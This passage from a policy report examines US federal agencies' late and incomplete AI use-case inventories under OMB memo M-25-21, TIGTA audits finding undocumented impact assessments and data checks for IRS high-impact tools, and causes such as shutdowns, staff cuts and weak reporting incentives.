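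Transportation, Commerce, HHS, Justice and DHS had neither updated their inventories nor replied to FedScoop. Justice and DHS have 169 of the 445 high-impact uses, or 38%, including many of the government's law enforcement tools. Their late reporting leaves the public without information about the systems most likely to lead to an arrest.

DHS has since filled in most of its risk answers. Justice reported 314 uses to OMB for the 2025 file, but in April the department's *AI Inventory* page still had the 2024 list of 241 uses and described the rules under M-24-10, which OMB had replaced a year earlier. HHS had less to update because it classified only two of its 447 uses as high-impact.

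Some agencies kept revising their inventories after publishing them. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) first appeared on 10 February, almost two weeks late, and EPA posted new versions on 7 April and 4 May. Comparisons between agencies should therefore note the date of each list. An agency's own page may be months ahead of OMB's consolidated file or, as at Justice, a year behind it.

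### The IRS audits

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, checked the agency's records for five deployed high-impact AI tools that help it select which cases to work on. TIGTA published the results in late September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov (2026), two of the five tools had no documented impact assessment. The IRS had assessed the other three under guidance older than M-25-21, so five months after the deadline, none had a documented assessment under the current rule.

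TIGTA also looked for evidence that the IRS had tested the quality of the data behind the tools. It found testing documents, which also covered oversight and validation, for one use and none for the other four. IRS staff said they had checked the data and found it fit for use. They may well have done so, but an auditor cannot confirm a check that was not recorded. Managers in the research unit that oversees the data "did not prioritize documenting or standardizing" the procedures, according to the passage quoted in FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*.

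All five tools draw on the IRS's Compliance Data Warehouse, whose internal web page advises staff not to rely on its data in place of the source systems when making operational decisions. If the warehouse data is wrong, an official who checks a tool's recommendation against it would be relying on the same error, and would have to open the original tax record to find it.

Five tools are too few to estimate how common these gaps are across the IRS or the government. The audit is still better evidence than the inventory because TIGTA asked for the documents. But the findings that ExecutiveGov and FedScoop describe cover paperwork, not how well IRS officials catch wrong recommendations, what training they have had, or how quickly the IRS could stop a faulty tool.

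At least two of the five tools that TIGTA examined were not on the public list as high-impact uses. The tabulation of OMB's file shows four high-impact uses for the whole Treasury Department, and FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows* identifies one of them as an IRS tool for checking cloud infrastructure code, still in development. At most three of the four could therefore be deployed IRS uses. Treasury may have lawfully withheld the unlisted tools or classified them as high-impact later, but readers of the inventory would not have known that these tools were high-impact, or that their documents were missing.

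The IRS had 225 AI uses in its own inventory in December 2025, while Treasury's public inventory listed 61 for the agency. Some of the difference may be legitimate, since agencies can withhold sensitive uses and report common office tasks collectively. But GAO found in March 2026 that the IRS inventory omitted some of the ways the agency used AI.

An earlier TIGTA audit, from 2025, covered how the IRS checks whether its models are right. The IRS had begun to train the models that select returns on current tax data instead of past audit results. TIGTA said the agency should still use audit results, when it has them, to monitor and improve the models, according to Accounting Today's *IRS leveraging AI for audits amid layoffs*. A finished audit is the nearest thing the IRS has to a known correct answer. If many audits of flagged returns end with no change in the tax due, the model is probably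 flagging honest taxpayers, and officials are approving its choices. The federal inspectors general's website lists recommendations from that TIGTA audit as open, including one that the Chief Tax Compliance Officer require the heads of the two divisions that examine businesses to use governance processes.

An agency that plans to pass people from a failing chatbot to its staff would also need to know whether the staff solve their problems. In a June 2026 audit of IRS chat services, reported by MeriTalk, TIGTA counted 635,684 live chats in 2023 and 2024. The IRS had classified 290,181 of them (46%) as resolved, but the auditors warned that the data were too poor for a precise rate. The IRS could not explain why many chats ended early or went back to the phone lines, and it had not surveyed taxpayers after live chats since September 2022.

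### Why the gaps remain

OMB first told agencies to submit their inventories by 4 November 2025, which FedScoop notes fell within the 43-day government shutdown. OMB later moved that deadline to 22 December and the publication deadline from 2 December to 28 January, but it did not move the April deadline for the practices themselves. DHS had a second, partial shutdown that began before the April deadline and had lasted more than 50 days when FedScoop published its findings.

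The shutdowns are a fair excuse for posting a spreadsheet late, at least at DHS, but they do not explain the silence of the other four departments. ICE had been using Mobile Fortify since the spring of 2025, months before either shutdown, so it could have trained its officers before giving them the app. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the shutdown was no excuse for missing legal obligations because "people knew this deadline was coming up".

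**Missing guidance.** IRS research managers told TIGTA that, as of July 2026, they had not received instructions from the Treasury Department for carrying out M-25-21. Treasury was at fault for not sending any within 15 months, and this may explain why IRS teams documented their checks in different ways. But the IRS had adopted its own AI governance policy in February 2026, which calls for independent reviews of all high-impact uses. OMB had also required impact assessments since March 2024, so IRS staff did not need Treasury's instructions to know that a tool with no assessment was out of compliance.

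The IRS accepted both of TIGTA's recommendations. It introduced standard data quality checks on 13 July and promised to finish the impact assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline. M-25-21 would have required it to stop using the tools in the meantime, unless it had a waiver.

**Staff losses** are the most persuasive explanation, at least for the IRS. The administration pushed out nearly 20,000 federal technology, data and telecommunications employees in 2025, and the IRS lost about 40% of its IT staff, according to Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026). The research unit that compiles the IRS's AI inventory was among those that lost AI specialists. FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency's 'AI efforts will not succeed,' GAO says* (2026) adds that three of its directors who were heavily involved in AI resigned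 in May 2025. The IRS procurement office shrank by more than 40%, although about 80% of the agency's AI uses involve contracts. Agencies need such staff to get test results from vendors and to write the assessments that TIGTA could not find.

The government expanded its use of AI while cutting staff. Treasury's reported AI uses rose from 54 to 129 in a year, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that an "AI boom" would help make up for the departures. GAO warned that the IRS risked deploying systems without the resources to ensure their responsible use. The IRS technology team that paused support for 10 of its 11 projects came closer to meeting OMB's requirements than any unit that kept using its AI tools while postponing the required paperwork.

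Weak incentives to report accurately may explain the blank fields and changed labels, though none of the officials quoted in these accounts offered this explanation. After the deadline, an agency that truthfully reported a missing fail-safe on a deployed high-impact tool would have to switch the tool off or justify a waiver to OMB. An agency that left the field blank, or changed the label to "not high-impact", would usually face at most a question from a reporter. OMB could remove much of this advantage in the 2026 inventory by treating a blank for a deployed high-impact use as a "no" and publishing the reason for every downgrade next to the entry.
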